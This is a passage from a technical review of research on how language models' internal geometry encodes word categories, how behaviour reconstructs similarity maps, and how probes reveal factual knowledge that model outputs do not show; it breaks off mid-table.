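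In the organism tree, the plant and animal split gives some value x to "plant", y to "flower" and "tree", −x to "animal", −y to "bird" and "fish", and 0 to "organism". Multiplying by M replaces each word's value with a sum over all seven words, each weighted by f of its distance. For "plant" and "flower" this gives

plant: [f(0) − f(2)] x + 2[f(1) − f(3)] y = 1.801x + 1.047y

flower: [f(1) − f(3)] x + [f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)] y = 0.524x + 2.105y

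For an eigenvector, these must equal λx and λy, which requires

(1.801 − λ)(2.105 − λ) = 1.047 × 0.524

or λ² − 3.906λ + 3.242 = 0. The solutions are 2.71 and 1.20. With λ = 2.71, y is about 0.87 times x, so "plant", "flower" and "tree" have one sign and the animal words have the other.

The bird and fish split is simpler, giving 1 to "bird", −1 to "fish" and 0 to everything else. All the other words are equally far from both, so they stay at 0, and the eigenvalue is f(0) − f(2) = 1.967 − 0.166 = 1.80. The flower and tree split has the same eigenvalue, so any mixture of the two splits is also an eigenvector, and a plot of real data may show a mixture instead of either split alone.

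The three depth eigenvectors have eigenvalues of 3.47, 1.73 and 1.06. The finer splits have an eigenvalue of 1.80, only just above that of the second depth eigenvector, which does not separate birds from fish. Nava and Wyart cite a standard bound on how far noise can rotate an eigenvector, in which the sine of the angle is at most the size of the noise divided by the gap to the nearest other eigenvalue. The gap for the plant and animal split is 0.76, so noise of size 0.1 can rotate its eigenvector by less than 8 degrees. The gap for the finer splits is about 0.07, which is smaller than the noise, so the bound does not limit their rotation. The theory therefore predicts that, on this small tree, the top split is robust to noise and the lower ones are fragile.

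### Tests on word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory on real words, Nava and Wyart sampled subtrees of WordNet with three levels below the root and two children per word, which makes 15 words each. Only 21 root words had such subtrees, and they sampled up to 5,000 for each root. For every subtree they computed the k leading eigenvectors of the theoretical matrix (V_k) and of the dot products between the actual word vectors (U_k), and measured their overlap:

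g(k) = (1/k) ‖U_kᵀ V_k‖²

The overlap is 1 if the two sets span the same subspace, and averages k/15 for a random subspace. Because we compare subspaces, harmless mixing of vectors caused by ties does not lower the overlap.

The researchers ran the test on word2vec-style vectors, computed directly from the eigenvectors of the Wikipedia counts, and on the whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B. Both overlapped with the theory substantially more than they did when the vectors were shuffled among the words. A stricter baseline kept each subtree's own 15 vectors and shuffled only their positions in the tree. The real arrangement still did better, so the result doesn't come merely from the subtree containing related words. With two levels instead of three, 144 roots qualified, and most beat the stricter baseline.

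The agreement with word2vec is unsurprising, because the fitted curve and the vectors come from the same counts. Gemma's vectors come from a different kind of training, so their agreement is more informative. But the theoretical matrix for each subtree contains only tree distances and the two fitted numbers, so a model that had learned its taxonomy from dictionary definitions would also pass if its similarities fell with WordNet distance. The test shows that Gemma's vectors have the geometry that co-occurrence would produce. The argument that co-occurrence did produce it is that this explanation needs few additional assumptions.

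Nava and Wyart also constructed vectors from the fitted curve alone and applied Park and colleagues' method to them, with an independent 70% sample of words for each category. The differences between child and parent vectors were again nearly orthogonal to the parent vectors, and those in a shuffled-parent control were again far from orthogonal. The angles varied more than Gemma's and weren't exactly right angles even without noise. Park and colleagues had derived orthogonality from the effect of adding concept vectors, but Nava and Wyart constructed their vectors without any reference to adding concepts. Because they used WordNet distances, the result shows only that similarities falling with distance are enough to produce near-orthogonality, and doesn't establish that raw counts are enough.

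The evidence is strongest for unembedding vectors. The overlap was much weaker, though still above the baselines, in the middle-layer hidden states when Nava and Wyart gave Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B single words. The theory also doesn't cover ambiguous words, which they left out, or how a transformer learns.

### Circles and maps from the same cause

Karkada and colleagues, who include Nava and Wyart, explain other shapes the same way. In Wikipedia, how often two months co-occur depends mainly on how many months apart they are. When the entries of a matrix depend only on the gap between two points on a cycle, its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair of waves completes one cycle per year and has the largest eigenvalues, so plotting the months along this pair gives a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. For US states, the leading eigenvectors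 vary slowly across the map, which is why a linear probe can recover latitude and longitude.

These shapes appear in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of Gemma-2-2b. The curve of years in the Wikipedia vectors also has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers unusually heavily. The kinks suggest that the curve's shape depends partly on the training text.

Words don't need to appear together to form these shapes. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to chance level, and the months' 1,000-dimensional vectors still formed a circle in the right order. The information came from the rest of the vocabulary, since "ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were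 not. Nava and Wyart didn't try deleting every sentence that mentions both robins and birds, but if taxonomies behave the same way, "robin" would still be grouped with the birds.

### Learning categories by predicting the next word

Language models learn by predicting the next token, not by counting word pairs. *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) analyses this objective using a table S with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the training data and 0 otherwise. The paper subtracts each column's average, then decomposes the table into singular vectors, the counterpart of eigenvectors when rows and columns represent different things. In the paper's idealised setting, training moves the word and context vectors towards this decomposition.

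They illustrate it with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The first singular vector separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals such as trout and eagles. For a squared-error version of the objective, they show that training learns the dimensions with larger singular values faster, so the model learns broad distinctions before fine ones.

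Zhao and Thrampoulidis supply part of the theory of training that Nava and Wyart lack, but they don't model the transformer. They let each context have whatever vector fits it best, without checking whether a network could compute it. They also assume at least as many dimensions as vocabulary words, and Gemma-2B has far fewer dimensions than that.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* examines the training of two real models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, at 19 checkpoints. The loss is the model's error at predicting the next token, and its gradient g at a hidden state gives the direction in which a small change would affect the error most. For each of 12 properties, among them broad noun categories, a linear probe supplies k directions U out of the model's d dimensions. The study then calculates

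log₂ [ (Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²) / (k/d) ]

If 10 of 1,000 dimensions held 4% of the squared gradient instead of the 1% expected by chance, the measure would be 2. A property's Concept Energy is this measure minus its value for a probe trained on random labels.

For noun categories, Concept Energy was positive in every layer of Pythia-1B at every checkpoint from step 64 onwards, which means the prediction error was unusually sensitive to the directions that encode these categories. Across the 12 properties, the first peak in Concept Energy came before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated came before that rise for only 4 properties in each model, so the order depends on which measure is used. According to the study, Concept Energy also doesn't show that a model uses a concept.

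Its behavioural results show that the models learned more than the simplest word statistics. Pythia-1B's output probabilities were closest to word frequencies at training step 128 of 143,000 and then moved away from them, but word frequency remained easy to decode from the hidden states. A statistic can therefore persist in the internal geometry after the model's predictions have moved beyond it.

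### What follows from a statistical origin

Even if word statistics explain the hierarchy, the model may still have a real taxonomy and not only a record of which words go together. A model trained only on text has nothing else to learn a taxonomy from. If a statistical origin ruled out an implicit ontology, no such model could have one, however it used its hidden states.

Word statistics also reflect the world. "Ski" occurs near "December" because people in the northern hemisphere ski in winter, and the months form a circle in the co-occurrence counts because writers live through seasons. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) makes the related argument that where word co-occurrence reflects the structure of the world, models that learn from it should acquire representations whose structure maps onto the world, at least in limited domains such as space and colour.

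The statistical explanation removes a reason to infer from the geometry that the model has machinery devoted to hierarchy. If ordinary word co-occurrence produces orderly splits and near-right angles, they would not be a strange coincidence in a model without such machinery. Suppose a model with the machinery would show this geometry 95% of the time and a model without it 90% of the time. Finding the geometry would then multiply the odds that the model has the machinery by only about 1.06.

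Nava and Wyart write that the organisation may be useful for function but isn't driven by it. This claim is stronger than their results, which show only that the organisation can be explained without function. Training changes a language model's unembedding vectors only through their effect on prediction. Predicting well means capturing word statistics, so it is hard to separate the statistics from usefulness for prediction in these vectors.

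Unlike a table of word2vec vectors, a language model also processes text. Showing that its categories are part of that processing requires cases where a fixed table of word statistics would give a different result.

### Structure that a fixed table can't supply

Ambiguous words are one such case. Karkada and colleagues had to leave "May" out when computing the axes of the circle for their word vectors, because its single vector blends the month with the verb. In Gemma-2-2b, a prompt showing that "May" was a month solved the problem, and the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. A taxonomic version could use the ambiguous words that Nava and Wyart excluded. For example, it could place "bat" in sentences about caves and about baseball, and measure whether its hidden state moves between the branches for animals and for artefacts.

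Such a test would need a baseline that also has access to the context. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, represented texts by averaging the fixed vectors of their words, ignoring order. These averages could be used to identify which of twelve emotions a character felt in stories written to avoid naming the emotion, with AUCs of 0.84 to 0.88. Averaging over a sentence containing "cave" and "wings" would likewise move "bat" towards the animals. The hidden state would have to outperform this average, for example in sentences where word order or a negation determines the meaning.

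Researchers can also supply categories that don't exist in the corpus. *ICLR* (2025), a study of learning within a prompt, gave models sequences of familiar words produced by random walks on a graph, so the order of the words was unrelated to their usual meanings. As the prompt grew longer, the hidden states suddenly reorganized to match the graph. When the words already had a strong order, such as the days of the week, the new structure appeared but didn't replace the old one.

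Word statistics from training can't explain an arrangement that exists only in the prompt. But a random walk puts neighbouring words next to each other, so the model may be picking up co-occurrence within the prompt, or even just copying transitions it has already seen. *Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) mixed walks from two competing graphs and found both graphs in the hidden states at once, in orthogonal subspaces. Copying late-layer states from one run into another almost completely transferred the preference for one graph. The paper concludes that models both infer the structure and copy recent transitions. Neither study used a taxonomy. Telling a model once that an invented animal, a "dax", is a kind of bird would be a cleaner test, because "dax" would then have appeared near "bird" but never near "animal" or "feathers".

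A third approach is to compare a language model with fixed vectors on the same words. Barenholtz used linear probes to do this for places and historical figures. Averaged word vectors predicted 50 to 59% of the variance in places' coordinates and 42 to 57% of the variance in figures' year of death. Llama-2 did considerably better, mostly because it put people in the right century and places in the right country. But much of its advantage disappeared against a stronger baseline, which had one fixed vector for each Wikipedia article instead of each word. On year of death, these vectors matched Llama-2-7B. A gap between a language model and word2vec may therefore mean only that word2vec is a weak summary of the statistics.

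How a language model's hidden states differ from fixed word vectors matters more than how much they differ. Whales are mammals, but texts about them often mention the sea, boats and fish. If fixed vectors put "whale" among the fish and the hidden states put it among the mammals, the hidden states match the taxonomy where it disagrees with word statistics. Sakata and colleagues' linear map placed "dolphin" under fish, the kind of mistake we would expect from word statistics.

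## Reconstructing the internal similarity map from behaviour

If a tester could rebuild a model's internal similarities from its answers alone, there would be less reason to examine its hidden states. The same method would work on closed models, whose hidden states outsiders can't see. Schiekiera and colleagues measured how far this is possible for eight open, instruction-tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 5,000 common English nouns and ran over 17.5 million trials. In about 12.5 million forced-choice trials, the model picked two words from 16 candidates, and in about 5 million free-association trials, it replied with five words. They kept only the text of the replies.

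### From counts to a similarity map

Schiekiera and colleagues counted the replies in a table with one row per cue. Some responses are common whatever the cue, so they reweighted the counts by positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI). Let P(i, j) be the share of all responses that pair cue i with response j, and let P(i) and P(j) be the overall shares of that cue and that response. Then

PPMI(i, j) = max(0, log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))])

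Suppose a model gives ten responses to each of four cues:

| Cue | feather | fin | leaf | animal | nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| owl | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| robin | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| trout | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| oak | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

"Feather" occurs eight times, so an even spread would give each cue two. The owl has four, twice as many, so its weight for "feather" is log 2, or 0.69. The same calculation gives "animal" a weight of 0.29 for each of the three animals, "fin" a weight of 1.39 for the trout, and "leaf" a weight of 1.39 for the oak. "Nature" gets 0 for every cue because it is equally common for all of them.

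The similarity of two cues is the cosine between their rows. With the raw counts, it is 0.56 for owl and trout and 0.08 for owl and oak, which have only "nature" in common. Reweighting lowers these to 0.08 and 0. The second table lists the reweighted similarities alongside invented hidden-state cosines.

| Pair | Behaviour | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| owl, robin | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| owl, trout | 0.08 | 0.5 |
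| robin, trout | 0.08 | 0.4 |
| owl, oak | 0 | 0.1 |
| robin, oak | 0 | 0.1 |
| trout, oak | 0 | 0.2 |

RSA correlates the two columns, which gives 0.86 here. The score is high even though the behavioural map barely captures the category "animal". In that map, the trout is almost as far from the birds as from the oak, while in the hidden states it is much closer to the birds.

Schiekiera and colleagues computed each correlation over 500,000 pairs of nouns and repeated it for every layer. They first subtracted the average hidden state over the vocabulary, because hidden states in one layer tend to point in similar directions, which makes the nouns in every pair look similar.

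### How closely the two maps match

The table gives the average correlation with a model's hidden-state similarities, over eight models, all layers and four ways of extracting a word's vector.

| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

FastText, a public table of fixed word vectors computed from web text, matched the hidden states slightly better than the model's own free associations did. The first row is the cross-model consensus, which averages the similarities over every layer of the seven models other than the one under study.

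Schiekiera and colleagues write that forced choice recovers about 58% of the consensus's alignment with the target model. This figure is the ratio of two correlations, 0.43 for forced choice and 0.74 for the consensus, so it doesn't mean that forced choice recovers 58% of the map. Squaring each correlation gives the share of variance that one set of similarities predicts in the other, which is roughly 18% for forced choice and 55% for the consensus. By this measure, forced choice does about a third as well as the consensus. A better behavioural test could in principle beat the consensus.

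They also compared nearest neighbours. For each noun, they listed the k most similar nouns in the behavioural map and in the hidden states, and counted how many were on both lists. With k = 5, the overlap was 20% for forced choice, 18% for free association and 51% for the consensus. Two unrelated maps would share about 0.1%. With k = 200, forced choice reached 29% and the consensus 56%, compared with 4% by chance. So free association identifies a noun's nearest neighbours almost as well as forced choice does, and falls behind mainly on less similar nouns.

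The hidden-state map depends on how researchers extract the vectors. The mean correlation with forced choice was 0.35 for hidden states averaged over natural sentences, 0.43 for those from the question about a word's meaning, and 0.46 for those from the instructions for either task. The match peaked about 30% of the way through the layers with these fixed prompts and about 72% of the way through with the averaged sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that averaging over sentences mixes a word's senses and topics. The consensus also varied with the extraction method, from 0.57 for averaged sentences to about 0.80 for the prompts. There is therefore no single internal map that a behavioural test partly recovers, and even complete output probabilities would not determine the cosines in the final layer.

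When Schiekiera and colleagues sorted the nouns by WordNet's broad categories, they compared only pairs within a category, such as owl and trout. Forced choice did better than free association in 20 of 21 categories, by 0.32 for nouns of cognition and by 0.15 for animals. These scores measure how well behaviour recovers the differences among animals, for example, but not whether it separates animals from plants, so the study doesn't test a hierarchy.

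### Why forced choice recovers more

In forced choice, no candidate appears twice for the same cue, so two picks in each of 313 trials yield up to 626 different responses. About 610 remained on average after Schiekiera and colleagues discarded invalid replies. Free association produced about as many responses per cue, but most were repeats. The average cue drew only about 22 different words, out of roughly 18,600 that a model used in the whole experiment.

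The cosine between two rows depends on the responses they share. If the responses were random, two forced-choice rows would share about 74 words on average (610² / 4,999), and two free-association rows would share about 0.03. Free association therefore gives most pairs of cues a similarity of 0, whether they are distantly related or unrelated. If the model in the toy example had answered "night" for the owl, "red" for the robin, "river" for the trout and "acorn" for the oak, all six similarities would be 0 and RSA could not compute a correlation.

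Forced choice also makes the model compare words it would never produce in free association. Given "owl" and 16 random nouns, it might have to choose "branch" over "invoice", which shows how it ranks weak relations. Consistent with the sparseness explanation, Schiekiera and colleagues also found that compressing the response tables to a few hundred dimensions, which increases the overlap between rows, improved the match for free association but hardly changed it for forced choice.

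### What answers add to other models' geometry

A correlation of 0.43 could reflect something particular to the model or something all eight models share. To separate these possibilities, Schiekiera and colleagues used a regression to predict the hidden-state similarity of two nouns. The baseline used FastText, BERT and the consensus, and the full version added both kinds of behaviour. They fitted the regression on pairs from 80% of the nouns and tested it on pairs from the remaining 20%, so both words in every test pair were new.

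The baseline had an R² of 0.569 and the full version 0.587, a gain of 0.018. Yet the paper also reports a larger average gain, 0.022, from forced choice alone, and 0.002 from free association alone. The appendix repeats these figures without reconciling them. An extra predictor can slightly worsen predictions for new words, which might explain why the full version gained less than forced choice alone. But when the analysis was repeated without subtracting the average hidden state, the full version gained more (0.010) than forced choice alone (0.004) and free association alone (zero) combined.

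The gain is small whichever figure is right. The baseline leaves 43.1% of the variance unexplained, and a gain of 0.022 is about a twentieth of that. Forced choice alone would predict roughly 18% of the variance, so most of what it recovers is already in the geometry of other models. Behaviour added more in some cases, mainly with averaged sentences, where the consensus is weaker. With averaged sentences, it added 0.159 for Gemma 2 9B. The regression used raw counts to keep information about the test words out of the fitting. This probably put free association at a disadvantage, because it benefits from reweighting.

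Schiekiera and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the eight models had produced a noun's profile of behavioural similarities. It was right 99.96% of the time with forced choice and 58.7% with free association, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so the answers contain much that is specific to each model. Together with the regression, this suggests that much of the variation between models' choices is only weakly related to differences in their hidden-state similarities. For example, a tendency to pick words near the start of the candidate list could identify a model without showing how it groups animals.

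### Whether models share one geometry

The strength of the consensus fits a wider hypothesis. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that as neural networks become more capable, their internal similarities converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They describe a network f by the similarity it gives each pair of items,

K(x_i, x_j) = f(x_i) · f(x_j)

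and compare networks by the overlap of their nearest neighbours under K. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. The items needn't be the same for both networks. For Wikipedia images and their captions, Huh and colleagues compared an image model's similarities between the pictures with a language model's similarities between the captions. Better language models matched image models more closely. One of their explanations is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, so general training leaves less room for differences.

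If this is right, a researcher could learn much about a closed model's geometry by measuring open ones. But Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the representations have not become more alike. Many scores are above zero even for unrelated data, and they are higher when the vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also often report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

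Gröger and colleagues correct the similarity score by repeatedly shuffling which caption goes with which image and recomputing the score, including the search for the best pair of layers. The score that only 5% of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero. If that threshold is 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.20. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between the score and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two whole tables of similarities, but stayed near 0.85 for shared nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on a common overall geometry.

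*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest neighbours are local and ignore exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, the share of links that two networks' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. After the same correction, this overlap also generally grew with capability. When the lengths of the shared links also had to agree, the trend flattened at both the local and global scales.

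Even the loss of the global trend is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum taken over layers can itself remove such a trend, and they consider global convergence an open question.

None of this overturns the consensus result for the eight models. Schiekiera and colleagues averaged over layers instead of picking the best one, and a neighbour overlap of 51% is far above the chance level of 0.1%. Interpreting the agreement is harder. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random, untrained weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so some agreement between models may come from their common architecture. Schiekiera and colleagues don't report a consensus figure for untrained models, so we can't tell how much of the 0.74 comes from training. Overlapping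 training text may also contribute, since word statistics alone can produce a hierarchy. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

### Maps from prompts alone

Some researchers infer an internal map from a model's answers without hidden states to compare it with. Rothenfusser and Blando (2025), in *Vector Ontologies as an LLM world view extraction method*, define a vector ontology as a space whose axes are meaningful properties of some domain. They built one for music using eight Spotify audio features, including energy, danceability and tempo. They divided each axis into six ranges, giving about 1.7 million positions, and described the scheme in the prompt. They then had GPT-4o-mini place 50 genres in the space, using 47 phrasings for each genre, such as "Play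 me jazz songs".

The placements were consistent. The 47 phrasings produced 12.5 different positions on average, at a mean distance of 0.156 from their centre, compared with 0.765 for random positions. Random positions are a weak baseline, though, because a model that put every genre in the same place would score perfectly. Comparing phrasings for jazz with phrasings for metal would be a better test. Rothenfusser and Blando's check on accuracy is stronger. They computed each genre's centre from the features of about 15 million songs, and the model's centres were 0.46 away on average, compared with 0.66 when the genres were randomly paired.

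These results show that GPT-4o-mini can describe genres fairly accurately on scales it is given, but not that it arranges genres along those scales internally. The prompt supplied the eight axes, so the map would have had them whatever the model's hidden states looked like. A system that looked up written descriptions of each genre and converted them into numbers could produce the same map. Rothenfusser and Blando call their access to the model's world model "very indirect".

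Nobody outside the company can check a closed model's map against its hidden states. Sensible neighbours may not be enough to show that the two match, because free association also gives sensible neighbours for most words, yet its map had a correlation of only 0.18 with the hidden states of the eight open models.

### Models and people across tasks

Psychologists have long inferred maps of human concepts from behaviour, often by asking which of three items is the odd one out. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues that compared people with ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 in this way, using 4.7 million judgements about 1,854 objects. A fitting procedure turned each group's judgements into a space of 66 dimensions. One of the models' dimensions was related to animals, although the task hadn't asked about categories. The models' spaces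 were strongly aligned with the human one.

A match on one task may not carry over to another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) built a map from GPT-3's choices among triplets. The map accounted for 80% of the variance in distances estimated from human triplet choices, and 82% of the variance in distances estimated from human feature lists. But people's maps agreed across tasks, while the models' maps didn't. GPT-3 is several generations old, so the size of the effect may have changed. Still, if a model's map changes with the task, a tester who uses only one task has measured the model's behaviour in that task and can't assume a single ontology behind it.

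Recent comparisons of human and model categories have produced conflicting results. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) gives examples in which models matched "cat" with "rat", a thing of the same type, while people chose "meow", an association. The paper cautions that a few examples can't support a strong conclusion. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) reports that models often gave associations when asked for categorical relations. When asked for the antonym of "chair", which has none, they tended to answer with something like "table". Differences between the tasks may explain part of the conflict. The first resembles forced choice, while producing an antonym is open-ended and also tests whether the model will decline to answer.

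Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) had 21 models list properties of abstract concepts and counted how often each kind of property came up for each concept. The best model's counts had a mean correlation of about 0.37 with people's, while the estimated ceiling for agreement between groups of people was about 0.97. The models' counts resembled each other much more closely than they resembled people's. Strong agreement among models is therefore not evidence that their shared categories match people's.

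With open models, researchers can compare hidden states directly with human judgements. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) did this for LLaMA3-70B. The model's internal vectors followed human category structure more clearly than fixed word vectors did. When used to pick the odd one out, however, they scored below 67.67%, the study's estimate of the highest accuracy possible given how much people disagree with each other.

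Few studies have compared human judgements, a model's answers and its hidden states for the same items. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 triplet judgements from each of 77 open-weight models, using concepts that people had already judged. Because the weights are open, researchers can also extract the models' hidden states for those concepts. Schiekiera and colleagues list triplet comparisons as a task to try next.

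## Knowledge in hidden states that answers do not show

Similarity maps show how a model arranges words, but not whether the arrangement is right. Tests for hidden knowledge use questions with known answers, so researchers can compare how well hidden states and outputs separate true answers from false ones. *Inside-Out* introduced a way to measure hidden knowledge of facts such as who wrote a particular book.

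### Ranking the possible answers

A single reply is a crude test of whether a model knows a fact. The reply can change with the wording of the question or the method of picking tokens, and a model that answers "NYC" may still rank "New York City" below "Boston". *Inside-Out* therefore scores many possible answers to the same question. If S(q, a) is the score of answer a to question q, K is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in which the correct answer scores higher:

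K = (pairs with S(q, correct) > S(q, wrong)) / (all pairs)

A tie counts as a failure. K equals 1, defined as full knowledge of the fact, when every correct answer outranks every wrong one.

The value of K depends on the score S. The study tried three scores that use only token probabilities:

- The generation probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens when the model gets the question.
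- The length-adjusted probability takes the nth root of that product for an answer of n tokens, so long answers aren't at a disadvantage.
- P(True) comes from a second prompt, which proposes an answer and asks for the letter A if it is correct and B if it isn't. The score is the probability of A when only those two letters count.

The internal score comes from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model has processed the question and the answer. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the average K is significantly higher with the internal score than with every external score.

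One of the study's questions for Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. But B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Generation | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
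| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two correct and four wrong answers make eight pairs. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" scores higher than three of the wrong answers and the same as "BMW Group", while "Volvo" scores higher than two, so K is 5/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, and K depends only on the ranking. As a yes-or-no classifier, though, the probe would reject all six answers, because it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct.

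K resembles AUC, but AUC usually pools the answers to all questions. Suppose a model knows who wrote famous books but guesses who wrote obscure ones. A score that measured only a book's fame would have a high AUC, because most correct answers would be about famous books. Its K would be 0, because all answers to the same question would tie.

### Correct answers that the model never gives

*Inside-Out* used about 1,700 questions on four relations: a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer and a musician's record label. The researchers chose these because each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question, they collected the model's greedy answer, which always takes the most probable next token, and 1,000 answers sampled from the model's probabilities. A different language model compared each answer with the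 reference answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of its verdicts by hand and estimated its accuracy at over 99%. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the researchers added it to the candidate answers.

The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and relation. On average it exceeded the best external score by 40% in relative terms (an increase from 0.50 to 0.70, for example, would be 40%). The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, and Llama's gap would have been considerably larger without it. How much hidden knowledge researchers find therefore depends on how good their external scores are.

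In 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In some of these, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate when it was added to the list. The figure was 7.2% after excluding questions where a correct answer appeared in any wording or where the reference answer's generation probability was 1% or higher. Luck can't explain this, because spouse questions had over 200 different candidates on average, and a random score would rank the one correct answer first among 200 only 0.5% of the time.

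A probe that ranks answers well could also help a model choose among them. Greedy answers were correct 21.2% of the time, and picking the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7%. With the reference answers added to the samples, it would have been 32.0%. The comparison leaves out P(True), so it doesn't show whether the best output score would have chosen as well as the probe. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained the least, going from 22.7% to 23.7%. This can happen because K measures how well a score orders the whole list, and the choice depends only on which answer comes first.

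### A model that says YES every time

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the output scores. They gave models a list of premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. The 600 arguments combined 30 logical structures with 20 topics. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a foil, a false conclusion made by a single change of meaning, such as reversing a claim or swapping two of the things it mentions.

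Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered YES in all 1,200 trials, so it was right in exactly half of them. Yet a linear probe on its hidden states separated true conclusions from foils with an AUC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training data.

The model's output scores also contained most of this information. The model says YES whenever its logit margin, m, is above 0. This margin had an AUC of 0.887 without any training. The trouble was that m was positive on every trial, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Six invented trials show how a margin can rank conclusions well while the answers look useless:

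| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | 3.7 | YES | YES |
| true | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| false | 3.0 | YES | YES |
| true | 2.8 | YES | YES |
| false | 2.5 | YES | NO |
| false | 2.2 | YES | NO |

The true conclusion has the larger margin in eight of the nine pairs of one true and one false conclusion, giving an AUC of 0.89. With the threshold at 0, three of the six answers are right. Raising it to 2.7 makes five right without changing the model.

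Villuri and colleagues fitted a threshold on 29 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for all 30. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labelled examples, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are true. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average margin moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, the ranking of the trials stayed largely the same, and accuracy reached 81.4%. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%, which suggests that reasoning brings improvements that changing the threshold can't.

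The researchers then varied the model, the wording of the question, the answer words and the order of the options. In the 90 combinations with meaningful answer words, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The margin's AUC changed much less. Training the model to please users doesn't seem to cause the lean towards YES, because the 0.6B version without that training already had it.

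Larger models in the same family left the probe little to add. Rounding accounts for the small mismatches in the gap row.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free text | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC, logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC, probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
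| Gap between probe and margin | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free text because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Someone who graded only the text might conclude that the larger model was worse at logic. The probe's remaining advantage of 0.008 is barely distinguishable from zero. But the probe gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 trials that the 4B model got wrong, so a little of what it detects does not appear in the answers.

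### Miscalibrated, concealed and absent verdicts

Villuri and colleagues propose comparing the margin with a probe whenever a model's answers are no better than guessing. They distinguish three cases:

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would recover the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a different threshold |
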